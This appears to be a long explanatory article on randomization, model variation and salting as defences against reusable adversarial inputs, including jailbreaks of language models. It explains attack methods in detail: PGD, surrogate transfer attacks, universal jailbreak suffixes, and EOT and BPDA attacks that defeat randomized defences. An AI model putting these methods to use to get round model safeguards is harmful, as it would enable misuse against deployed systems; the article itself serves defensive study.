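# Randomization and model diversity as a defence against reusable adversarial inputs

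## Adversarial inputs, transfer and password salts

An adversarial input is designed to make a machine learning model err or break its rules. For an image classifier, it is typically an ordinary photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice. For a language model, it is text, and the term includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers have worked on the problem since about 2013, and most of that work concerns one attacker and one model.

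Copying adds a second difficulty. A developer may train a model once and install it on thousands of phones, mail servers or company networks, all with the same parameters. An input that fools one copy will fool the others, or have the same chance of fooling them if the model's answers are randomized, so an attacker can find one such input and reuse it any number of times. Designers of password systems faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Their remedy, called a salt, is simple and takes little computation, which raises the hope that something similar could work for models.

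### A panda and a string of text

In the best-known image example, which appears in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), adding a faint pattern of pixel changes to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, by moving each input value by 0.007 in the network's own units, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

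Goodfellow and colleagues used arithmetic to explain why such small changes can fool a model. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight of average size $m$ and adds the results. Someone who shifts every input by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by $\epsilon m n$. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 values. With weights averaging 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the total rises by about 10.5, which can easily exceed the difference between two labels' scores. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because they lower the total about as often as they raise it. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for this calculation to apply, and their attacks bear this out.

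In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for a string of text that would make a language model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. They used small open models whose weights they could inspect, and required one string to work for many requests and several models at once. They then tried the resulting strings on commercial models they could not inspect. The strings succeeded in up to 84% of cases on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. Part of that spread may be because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the example shows how an attacker can develop an input on models they can inspect and use it against models they can't.

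### How a gradient attack finds one

A classifier's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. In training, the developer computes how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and adjusts the weights to bring it down. An attacker can run the same calculation with the roles swapped, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels to push the loss up. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of this kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for a repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), as the standard test:

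1. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction in which a change would raise the loss.
2. Move every pixel a small fixed step in that direction.
3. Put any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat until the loss stops rising.

In symbols, with $x$ the original image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $S$ the set of allowed changes:

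$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

For example, suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, with a step size of 0.010 and a limit of 0.031 in either direction. If the gradient points upwards at every step, the first three steps move the pixel to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The fourth would move it to 0.540, which is above the limit, so the projection returns it to 0.531.

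An attack that increases the loss step by step could get stuck at a local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment does not rule out a rare input with a much higher loss that gradient-based attacks would miss.

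The set $S$ is the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the image. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes its purpose as ensuring that a person would still give the altered image its original label. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. A common limit for small colour photographs is 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256.

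Text fits this scheme badly. A word can't be changed by 0.01, so Zou and colleagues used the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), then tried the candidates and kept the best. Researchers also haven't agreed on a budget. They cap the length of the added string, the number of search steps or the number of tries, and results under different caps are hard to compare.

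### What the attacker can see

PGD uses the model's gradient, which an attacker can compute exactly only with the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this access to include the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence. If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draw. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it, and someone who takes apart a phone app that contains a model may have it too.

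An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) assumed an attacker who saw only the label for each chosen input. The attack made a network hosted by MetaMind misclassify 84.24% of the adversarial inputs. Some attacks have intermediate access. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an attack that can read a language model's token probabilities but not its gradients.

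An attacker can target a black-box model by using a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns or trains in order to prepare inputs for the real one. This works because inputs that fool one model often fool another that does the same job, a property called transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google and trained a surrogate on the answers. The surrogate was a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and inputs built against it fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94%.

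They also measured transfer on pictures of handwritten digits. They split the training data into five sets with no pictures in common, trained one model on each, and tested every model on inputs built against the others. More than 94% of the inputs transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% between neural networks. The 49% is striking for models that shared no training pictures, but it probably overstates how often subtler changes would transfer, because the neural network experiment allowed large changes, up to 0.3 per pixel. Transfer rates varied widely when the surrogate and target were different kinds of model. Neural networks misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of inputs built against other kinds of model, and decision trees between 47.20% and 89.29%.

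The transfer rate is the share of inputs fooling one model (the surrogate) that also fool another (the target). Papers differ on the denominator. *JailBound* (2026) divides by all attacks prepared on the surrogate, including those that failed there. If 50 of 100 attacks work on the surrogate, and 40 of those 50 (and no others) also work on the target, the transfer rate is 80% by the first definition and 40% by *JailBound*'s.

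### Two ways of keeping score

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial inputs to make it resist them, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy was 46% under their white-box attack and 64% when the attacks came from a surrogate, so keeping the weights from the attacker raised it by 18 points. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack than those tried could lower it.

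Attack success rate, the usual measure for language models, is the share of attempts in which the adversarial input works. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only when at least four of five judges ruled the response harmful. By that standard, a single persuasive message, with no feedback or search, succeeded in 7.63% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5.

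An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how responses are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and scored the same attack in different ways. The success rate was 96.0% when they checked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored the responses using detailed instructions. Much of the gap came from harmless replies. Of the 50 responses they reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

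An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Any defence whose response to the same input varies between attempts must account for this.

### Salts and precomputed tables

A system can check passwords by storing only their hashes. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters and is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the system hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the password file has to guess likely passwords, hashing each one and checking for a match.

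The weakness is that everyone uses the same procedure. In *Password Security*, Morris and Thompson (1979) described how this affected Unix, the operating system developed at Bell Laboratories. Their machine could hash a 250,000-word dictionary in about five minutes, and a dictionary search found roughly a third of the passwords in a collection of 3,289. Checking a guess against the whole collection took essentially no longer than checking it against one password. A thief can also hash the dictionary once, store the results in a table, and use it to look up any password hash from any site that uses the same function.

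A salt is a random value that the system draws when a user sets a password, mixes into the password before hashing, and stores in plain view beside the hash. Suppose two people on different sites both choose "sunflower" (the hashes here are invented):

| Account | Salt | Hash without salt | Hash with salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, site 1 | 19 | 7f3a | c204 |
| Ben, site 2 | 83 | 7f3a | 51be |

Without salts, the thief can open both accounts using one row of the table, "sunflower = 7f3a". Salts prevent this because that row no longer matches either account, and cracking c204 doesn't help the thief crack 51be.

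If passwords are unsalted, a thief with 1,000 likely passwords and 200 stolen hashes needs only 1,000 hash computations, all of which can be done before the theft and reused after it. If every account has a different salt, the thief needs 1,000 computations for each account, or 200,000 in all. Preparing in advance would mean hashing each password with every possible salt. The Unix salt had 12 bits, or 4,096 possible values, so a table of 1,000 rows would grow to 4,096,000. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute, require at least 32 bits, which would increase the table to more than four trillion rows.

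A thief who wants only Ana's password needs 1,000 computations with or without the salt, because the thief can read "19" in the file and hash every guess with 19 attached. Morris and Thompson said that the salt does not make any individual password harder to find from scratch. Unpredictability and a deliberately slow hash function are what protect a single password. Most of Morris and Thompson's measures served to frustrate someone collecting passwords in bulk from many systems. By their account, attackers after one particular password had never been very successful anyway.

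LASEC (2003), a security laboratory in Lausanne, announced that Windows password hashes could be calculated in advance because, unlike those of Unix, they used no salt. The laboratory's Oechslin, in *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, compressed the results into 1.4 gigabytes, enough to fill two CD-ROMs, and could then crack 99.9% of alphanumeric Windows passwords in 13.6 seconds each. Such tables are still in use. Losby (2026), in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1*, released a set on behalf of the security firm Mandiant to push the remaining users off an obsolete Windows login protocol. With these tables, hardware costing under $600 can recover a key in less than 12 hours.

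A salt does not need to be secret. NIST's glossary describes it as a "non-secret value", usually used to stop an attacker from reusing work done on one instance against another. NIST's guidelines treat a secret key as a separate, additional measure. A system may hash or encrypt once more with a key stored away from the password file, which makes guessing impractical, but only while the key stays secret.

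A model deployed as thousands of identical copies has the same weakness as an unsalted password hash. An attacker can search at leisure on one copy, or on a surrogate, and reuse the resulting adversarial input against every copy, just as a table of precomputed hashes can be reused wherever the same unsalted hash is used. Salting does not carry over directly to models. A salt can change a hash completely because two hashes of the same password don't need to resemble each other. Two variants of a model, however, must agree on almost every ordinary input to do the same job, and the neural networks that Papernot and colleagues trained on entirely separate images still shared about half or more of their adversarial inputs. Could a developer randomize some detail of each copy, and publish it without harm, so that an input found on one copy would be useless against the next?

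## The argument for varying the model, premise by premise

The answer depends on what the developer randomizes. Papers on these defences use "key", "seed" and "randomness" for different things, so it helps to sort the defences by when the defender draws the random value and who can know it without the defence failing.

| Kind of variation | When the defender draws it | Who may know it |
|---|---|---|
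| Salt | Once for each deployment | Anyone |
| Secret key | Once for each deployment | Only the defender |
| Per-query randomness | Afresh for every answer | Anyone may know the distribution, but nobody the coming draw |
| Rotation | Every so often | Anyone may know past values, but nobody the next one |

A developer can combine these methods. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, proposed a salt that gives each customer one of several models at random. They also suggested rotation, with some models held back and released once attackers start to beat the current ones. Their scheme has no per-query randomness, because each model always gives the same answer to the same input.

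A secret key needs more justification than the rest. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) start from Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography under which the defender keeps only a small value secret and assumes that the attacker knows the rest of the design. They add that the defender must be able to replace the value easily if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A fresh random draw for each answer meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, since an attacker can find it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they got. A key can also be hard to replace. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defence that transforms each image with a key before passing it to the model, and changing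 the key means retraining the model, which is not easy if the model is large.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a seller derives each customer's copy from a random seed, and one seed leaks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, require such seeds to stay secret, although the seller can delete them once the copies exist. With the seed and the seller's original model, an attacker could rebuild that customer's copy and search it for adversarial inputs. This harms that customer but leaves the others no worse off. The seed has worked as a salt, since reading the salt "19" beside Ana's hash doesn't help a thief with Ben's.

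If every seed leaks, and the attacker rebuilds all the copies and finds one input that fools most of them, then the defence relied on the seeds as secret keys, whether or not the developer called them that. If the seed instead drives per-query randomness, anyone who holds it can predict every draw and is in effect attacking an ordinary fixed model.

The opposite mislabelling occurs in *Sitatapatra* (2019), which embeds a "key" in each network that functions as a salt, although it is meant to be kept secure. Someone with access to a protected system can still construct inputs that fool it by observing its inputs and outputs, but those inputs are supposed to fail on a system with a different key.

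If a vendor has only six variants and 10,000 customers, about 1,667 customers share each variant. Choosing among six variants is like using a 2.6-bit salt, whereas NIST requires at least 32 bits so that accounts rarely share a salt. An attacker can cover every customer with six searches, one for each variant. An attacker who buys copies at random would need about 15 purchases, on average, to own all six variants.

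An attacker who owns the whole set can also search for a single input that fools every model in it. Abdelnabi and Fritz tried this on four image classifiers trained to resist each other's adversarial inputs. Inputs built against all four together reduced each model's accuracy to 0.1% or less. When they built inputs against only three, the model left out still classified 96.9% of them correctly in one case and 98.4% in another.

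Even two variants can be useful if access to them differs. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) suggests that a vendor sell one version to the mass market and another to industry, so that adversarial inputs developed on the first fail on the second. This protects industrial customers as long as attackers can't get an industrial unit, so it is closer to keeping a secret than to salting.

### The four premises

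Vörös, in *Locking it down*, makes the case for salting language models, since many companies deploy the same few with little customization. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Finding an adversarial input is costly, and replaying it is cheap.
2. An input found on one variant seldom works on another.
3. Nobody can find, at a similar cost, an input that works on most variants.
4. Variation leaves the model's ordinary performance intact.

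Therefore the attacker's total cost grows with the number of targets.

Premise 1 is easier to defend when it says that a successful input is easy to replay than when it says that one is expensive to find. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) imagines an attacker who submits ordinary test pictures to a classifier with a 2% error rate. After about 50 pictures the attacker finds a mistake, then submits that picture repeatedly, which raises the error rate to about 99.5% across 10,000 submissions. But the same example counts against the claim that search is expensive, because the attacker needs only about 50 pictures. Some attacks need no search, like the single persuasive messages in the red-team study of Anthropic's models. If each search costs a dollar, forcing the attacker to repeat it for every target adds only a dollar per target.

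Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, and many defences have evidence only for premise 2. Let $f(x)$ be the share of variants that an input $x$ fools. Premise 2 is that $f(x)$ is small, on average, for inputs found by searching one variant. Premise 3 is that no feasible search will find an input for which $f(x)$ is large. An attacker who knows about the variation will look for such an input, so a low average is weak evidence that the defence works.

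Vörös took 300 jailbreaks that always worked on each of two small open models, fine-tuned the models to change how they represent a refusal internally, and tried the same jailbreaks again. They succeeded 2.75% of the time on one altered model and 1.35% on the other. This is good evidence that the change stops jailbreaks prepared on the original model, which is premise 2. The experiment doesn't test premise 3, because Vörös didn't search for a jailbreak that works on both the original and the altered model.

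The results for premise 4 are mostly encouraging. Abdelnabi and Fritz measured 93.5% to 94.1% accuracy on unaltered photographs for their sets of three to eight models, against 94.13% for a normally trained model. Zhang and colleagues' method, which alters a finished model instead of training a new one, takes less computation but loses more accuracy. Accuracy on the same collection of photographs fell from 96.3% to between 94.0% and 94.5%, which means the altered model makes roughly one and a half times as many mistakes.

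### What each target costs

A simple model shows how the premises affect the attacker's cost per target. Suppose one search costs $S$ = $1,000, there are $N$ = 10,000 targets, and replaying an input is free. If the targets are identical, an input found in one search works on all of them, so the attacker pays $S/N$, or 10 cents, per target. If nothing transfers, the attacker must search separately for each target and pays $1,000 each time.

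A transfer rate $r$ of 5% sounds close to nothing, but it gives a result much nearer to the identical copies. One search opens about 500 targets, so each costs

$$\frac{S}{rN} = \frac{1{,}000}{0.05 \times 10{,}000} = 2 \text{ dollars.}$$

The variation has made each target 20 times as expensive, instead of the 10,000 times that perfect separation would have achieved. Zhang and colleagues found that between 5.4% and 27% of adversarial inputs carried over between copies trained separately on the same data, so the 5% figure is also near the end of the range most favourable to the defender. At 27%, a target costs 37 cents.

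To reach more targets, the attacker can collect several inputs and try each one on every target. If each input has an independent chance $r = 5\%$ of working on any given target, then $k$ inputs open a share $1-(1-r)^k$ of the targets. With 45 inputs that is about 90%, or 9,000 targets for $45,000, which is $5 each. The later searches are poor value because most of the targets their inputs work on are already open. The 45th search adds only about 52 targets, at $19 each.

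Whether $2 or $5 is enough to deter an attacker depends on what the target is worth. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to its cost. He notes that an attacker who wants money must expect to earn more than the attack costs, including failed attempts. By his account, criminals could sell access to infected computers for about $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. At that price, it might just be worth attacking identical copies at 10 cents each, but not varied copies at $2 each. An attacker who expects $50,000 from one particular bank will pay for the $1,000 search whether or not the copies vary.

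Assuming free replay is generous to an attacker who has 45 inputs to try. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who gets only one or a few chances to present an input to the victim, such as someone who alters a road sign and waits for a particular car. With one try per target, the attacker succeeds against 5% of targets however many inputs they have collected, unless they can tell which input suits which target. Limiting attempts or penalizing failed ones therefore makes variation a much stronger defence.

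The model also clarifies what "a similar cost" means in premise 3. If an input that works on every variant costs $U$ to find, it is cheaper per target than an input found on one variant whenever $U$ is less than $S/r$, which is $20,000 here. Searching against four models together, as Abdelnabi and Fritz did, takes roughly four times the computation per step, so a universal input could cost several times as much to find as an ordinary one and still be cheaper per target.

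### When failures go together

The calculation for 45 inputs assumed independence, and engineers have long known not to assume it. In the 1980s some hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how often such programs fail together. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, restate the result. Let $\Theta$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen task. Because some tasks are harder than others, $\Theta$ varies from task to task, and

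$$P(\text{two programs both fail}) = E[\Theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\Theta).$$

If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The variance is zero only if every task is equally hard, so even teams that never communicate produce programs that fail together more often than they would by chance.

For adversarial inputs, the programs become variants, the tasks become inputs, and $\Theta$ becomes $f(x)$, the share of variants that an input fools. Suppose the average of $f(x)$ is 5%. If every input fools exactly 5% of variants, the chance that an input fools both of two randomly chosen variants is 0.25%. If one input in 20 fools every variant and the rest fool only the variant they came from, the variance of $f(x)$ is 0.0475 and the chance of fooling both is 5%.

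In that second case, an attacker needs only one spare copy to identify the inputs that work everywhere. They build an input on one copy, test it on the spare, and discard it if it fails. On average, they find one that works everywhere after 20 searches, at a total cost of $20,000, or $2 per target. They then need only one attempt at each target.

Correlation can also work in the defender's favour. Variants may differ in how easily they are fooled, so that the same weak ones fall again and again while the attacker's new inputs keep failing on the strong ones. The table compares several patterns, all with the same average transfer rate of 5%:

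| Which inputs work on which targets | Searches | Targets opened | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% chance for every pair | 45 | about 9,000 | $5 |
| 9% chance on half the targets, 1% on the other half | 45 | about 6,750 | $6.67 |
| The same 500 targets fall to every input | 45 | 500 | $90 |
| One input in 20 works on every target | 20 on average | 10,000 | $2 |

An average transfer rate therefore leaves out much of what a defender needs to know. It would be more useful to report how the rate varies between inputs, and how often an input that has already fooled several variants fools one more.

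### Why a model is not a hash function

For passwords, the conclusion that costs grow with the number of targets has a proof. Bellare, Ristenpart and Tessaro, in *Multi-Instance Security and its Application to Password-Based Cryptography*, consider $m$ users whose passwords all come from a dictionary of $D$ words, with $c$ rounds of hashing for each guess. Distinct salts raise the work of recovering all $m$ passwords from about $cD$ hash computations to about $mcD$. They bound the attacker's advantage in a test that requires breaking every one of the $m$ instances. Leaving aside attacks on the encryption itself, $q$ hash computations give an advantage of at most about

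$$\left(\frac{q}{mcD}\right)^m.$$

With ten users and half the full amount of work, an attacker could expect to recover about five passwords, but the probability of recovering all ten is at most about one in a thousand. Bellare and colleagues argue that a defence can prevent mass compromise even though it can't prevent occasional individual ones.

The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns an unrelated random output for every new input. Changing the salt changes the input, so what the attacker learned under the old salt does not help under the new one. Cryptographers design real hash functions to approximate this behaviour, so premises 2 and 3 hold almost by construction. Premise 4 holds trivially, because a login system works equally well with any salt.

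A developer can't build models this way, because every variant has to learn the same task, often from the same data. Goodfellow points out that even a model that keeps changing must keep its decision boundary, the line between inputs that it puts in different classes, near the true one to do well on ordinary inputs. This limits how unpredictable the model can be. Premise 4 is thus in tension with premises 2 and 3, because the variants must agree on ordinary inputs but disagree about adversarial ones, which often differ from them imperceptibly. Abdelnabi and Fritz's results show that a developer can partly achieve this by training for it, at least with eight models or fewer.

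Searching a model for an adversarial input also differs from guessing a password. A wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, and a thief with a hundred salts must run a hundred separate searches. A model's loss shows whether a change to the input has helped, so an attacker with a hundred variants can average their losses and improve one input against all of them. Expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack that averages over a defence's random draws, uses the same idea. If the variants are similar enough, an input optimized against a sample of them will also work against variants the attacker has never seen. Much of the dispute over these defences is about how large that sample must be.

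### Where each defence is exposed

A salted model, with a different copy for each customer, depends most on premise 3. If the variation really works as a salt, the developer should be able to publish how the copies were made, and even the copies themselves, without making it easy to find one input that works on every copy. This is a severe test, and Zhang and colleagues set an easier one, in which attackers can query their own copy but don't know the training data or the seeds.

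A secret key can make the search in premise 1 expensive. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the classifier's outputs, but does not know the key. But if every customer's copy uses the same key, the copies are still identical. An attacker who finds an adversarial input, by stealing the key or by repeated querying, can replay it against all of them for 10 cents each.

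Per-query randomness doesn't separate customers either, because every copy draws from the same distribution. It relies on premise 3 with the random draws as the variants, meaning that no input an attacker can feasibly find should work on most draws. If an attacker finds an input that works on 60% of draws, it will work against about 60% of customers on the first attempt and about 94% within three attempts. Goodfellow notes that if the correct label is not a randomized classifier's most likely answer to some input, the classifier gets that input wrong at least half the time, however often the attacker repeats it. He calls any fixed model a "sitting duck", including one that randomizes its answers.

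Rotation weakens the other half of premise 1, cheap replay, by limiting how long an input works. An input that took $1,000 to find may work for a week instead of a year, so its cost is spread over fewer targets. This works only if the new model resists inputs that fooled the old one, which is premise 2 applied over time, and the attacker can't find an input that outlasts several changes. The replacement must also arrive before the attacker has finished replaying the input, which could take minutes if replay is free and 10,000 targets are online.

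## Random changes to each input and the attack that averages over them

The easiest way to add randomness to each query is to alter the input at random before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. In 2017 two groups tried this on photographs and got very good results at first. The next year Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of both defences to 0%, chiefly by averaging over the random draws. Later defences used more randomness and more elaborate transformations, but better attacks have also removed most of their apparent robustness.

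### Resizing, cropping and rebuilding the image

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, changed the size and position of each image. For a network that takes images 299 pixels square, their defence works as follows:

1. Draw a whole number $r$ from 299 to 330 and resize the image to $r$ by $r$ pixels.
2. Place the result at a random position in a square of 331 by 331 pixels, and fill the rest with zeros.
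3. Pass this to the original network, without any retraining.

An image 330 pixels wide fits in 4 positions, and one 299 pixels wide fits in 1,089. Across all sizes, there are 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues reasoned that an attack with many gradient steps fits its changes closely to one network, so a small shift or change of scale should spoil them. Even an attacker who has the weights can't know which combination will be used.

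The tests used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and included only those that all the networks classified correctly. Randomization lowered the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, by 2.7 percentage points on unaltered photographs. The table gives its accuracy under three attacks. The first takes one gradient step, and the other two, DeepFool and C&W, take many steps to search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify a photograph.

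| Attack | No randomization | Attacker ignores the randomization | Attacker uses 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, up to 10/255 per pixel | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

In the last column, the attacker knows about the defence and builds each input to fool 21 chosen patterns at once. Xie and colleagues did not try an attack on all 12,528 patterns, calling it "computationally impossible". Their method combined with a network trained on adversarial inputs came second of 107 entries in a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, while that network alone came 56th.

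The 98.3% is less impressive than it looks, because DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push its inputs back. Xie and colleagues showed this in an experiment without randomness. They built DeepFool inputs for images 330 pixels wide, which cut accuracy to 2.6%, then enlarged the images by one pixel, which brought accuracy back up to 99.4%. This supports premise 2 (an input found on one variant seldom works on another) for this kind of attack. It doesn't bear on premise 3, because DeepFool isn't designed to find inputs that work on most variants.

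Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations, three of them random. Cropping takes 30 random pieces of the image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. Total-variation minimization discards about half the pixels at random, then looks for the smoothest picture that agrees with the pixels it kept. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimizing it tends to remove faint patterns. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a library of a million small patches cut from clean photographs. It replaces each patch of the input with one picked at random from the ten closest patches in the library, so none of the attacker's pixels reach the network.

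Guo and colleagues gave two reasons to expect the defence to work. First, a random transformation forces the attacker to find a change that works for a whole distribution of images, which is harder than fooling the network on one. Second, total-variation minimization solves an optimization problem and quilting makes discrete choices, so both are hard to differentiate, and an attacker who needs gradients would have none to follow.

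When networks were retrained on quilted images, quilting stopped 80–90% of attacks built against an ordinary network. The defences did less well when the attacker had the retrained network itself, with accuracy falling from 65–70% to 31–50%, depending on the attack and the transformation. None of the attacks in these experiments took the transformation into account.

### Averaging over the draws

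Both defences assume that an attacker is stuck without knowing the coming draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) removes that obstacle by looking for an input that does well on average. Let $t$ be a transformation drawn from the distribution $T$, $f$ the network, $y$ the true label and $L$ the loss. The attacker tries to increase

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right].$$

The odds of each draw don't depend on the image, so $J$ is a weighted average of ordinary losses with fixed weights. For resizing and padding it is a sum of 12,528 terms. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, which lets the attacker move the gradient inside the expectation:

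$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\right].$$

(For continuous draws, such as Gaussian noise, this needs mild smoothness conditions.) The attacker doesn't have to compute every term. A sample of $m$ draws gives an estimate that is right on average:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)), y).$$

Each gradient in the sum runs back through the transformation to the original pixels. If a draw moved the image five pixels to the right, its gradient moves five pixels to the left before joining the average. The full attack is projected gradient descent (PGD) with the average in place of a single gradient:

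1. Start from the original image.
2. Draw $m$ transformations at random.
3. Apply each one to the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels.
4. Average the $m$ gradients.
5. Move every pixel a small step in the direction of the average's sign, and project back into the allowed range.
6. Repeat from step 2 with new draws, $k$ times in all.
7. Test the finished input on draws that the search did not use.

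The attack takes $k \times m$ gradient computations in total. Drawing new random changes in each round matters. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack used the same 21 patterns throughout, and Athalye and colleagues found that its inputs were overfitted to those patterns.

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 1, and gradients from single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3. PGD uses only the gradient's sign. A single draw gives the right sign with probability $\Phi(1/3)$, about 63%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging 30 draws reduces the standard deviation to $3/\sqrt{30}$, about 0.55, and raises the probability to $\Phi(1.83)$, about 97%.

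A 63% success rate helps the attacker more than it might seem, because an image has so many pixels. A pixel moved the wrong way cancels one moved the right way, so a step with 63% of its signs correct makes about 26% of the progress of a perfect step, and a step with 97% correct makes about 93%. In the earlier calculation for a linear model, perfect signs raised the total by 10.5. If every pixel were as noisy as this one, a single draw would raise it by about 2.7, and averaging 30 draws would raise it by about 9.8.

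### What averaging did to the 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference in 2018, all claimed or thought to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, where the design deprives an attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial inputs. This can result from random draws, steps with no usable derivative, or very long computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

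Xie and colleagues had reported 32.8% accuracy for resizing and padding. EOT reduced this to 0.0% while changing each pixel by at most 0.031. The attacks were also targeted, meaning the network had to give a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Athalye and colleagues counted an input as successful only if it worked on all ten draws, and every input did.

An input that fools the network on 80% of draws has only about an 11% chance of meeting that criterion by working ten times in a row, so when all the inputs meet it, they must typically work on nearly every draw. In the notation of the previous section, $f(x)$ is close to 1 for these inputs and premise 3 fails, so an attacker can replay one of them against every copy.

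A third defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero instead of changing the image. Its proposers had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. By averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 9% when each pixel could change by at most 0.015, and to 0% when the limit was 0.031.

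Attacking Guo and colleagues' defences required one more technique, because averaging doesn't help if the individual gradients are missing. Bit-depth reduction, one of their two non-random transformations, rounds each pixel to one of eight levels. Pixel values of 0.45 and 0.46 both become 0.43, so the computed gradient is zero, as if the pixel made no difference. But the output does follow the input over larger changes. Raising the pixel from 0.45 to 0.60 raises the rounded value from 0.43 to 0.57.

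Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) takes advantage of this. The attacker applies the real transformation $g$ when running the network forwards, but treats it as if it had changed nothing when computing the gradient backwards:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

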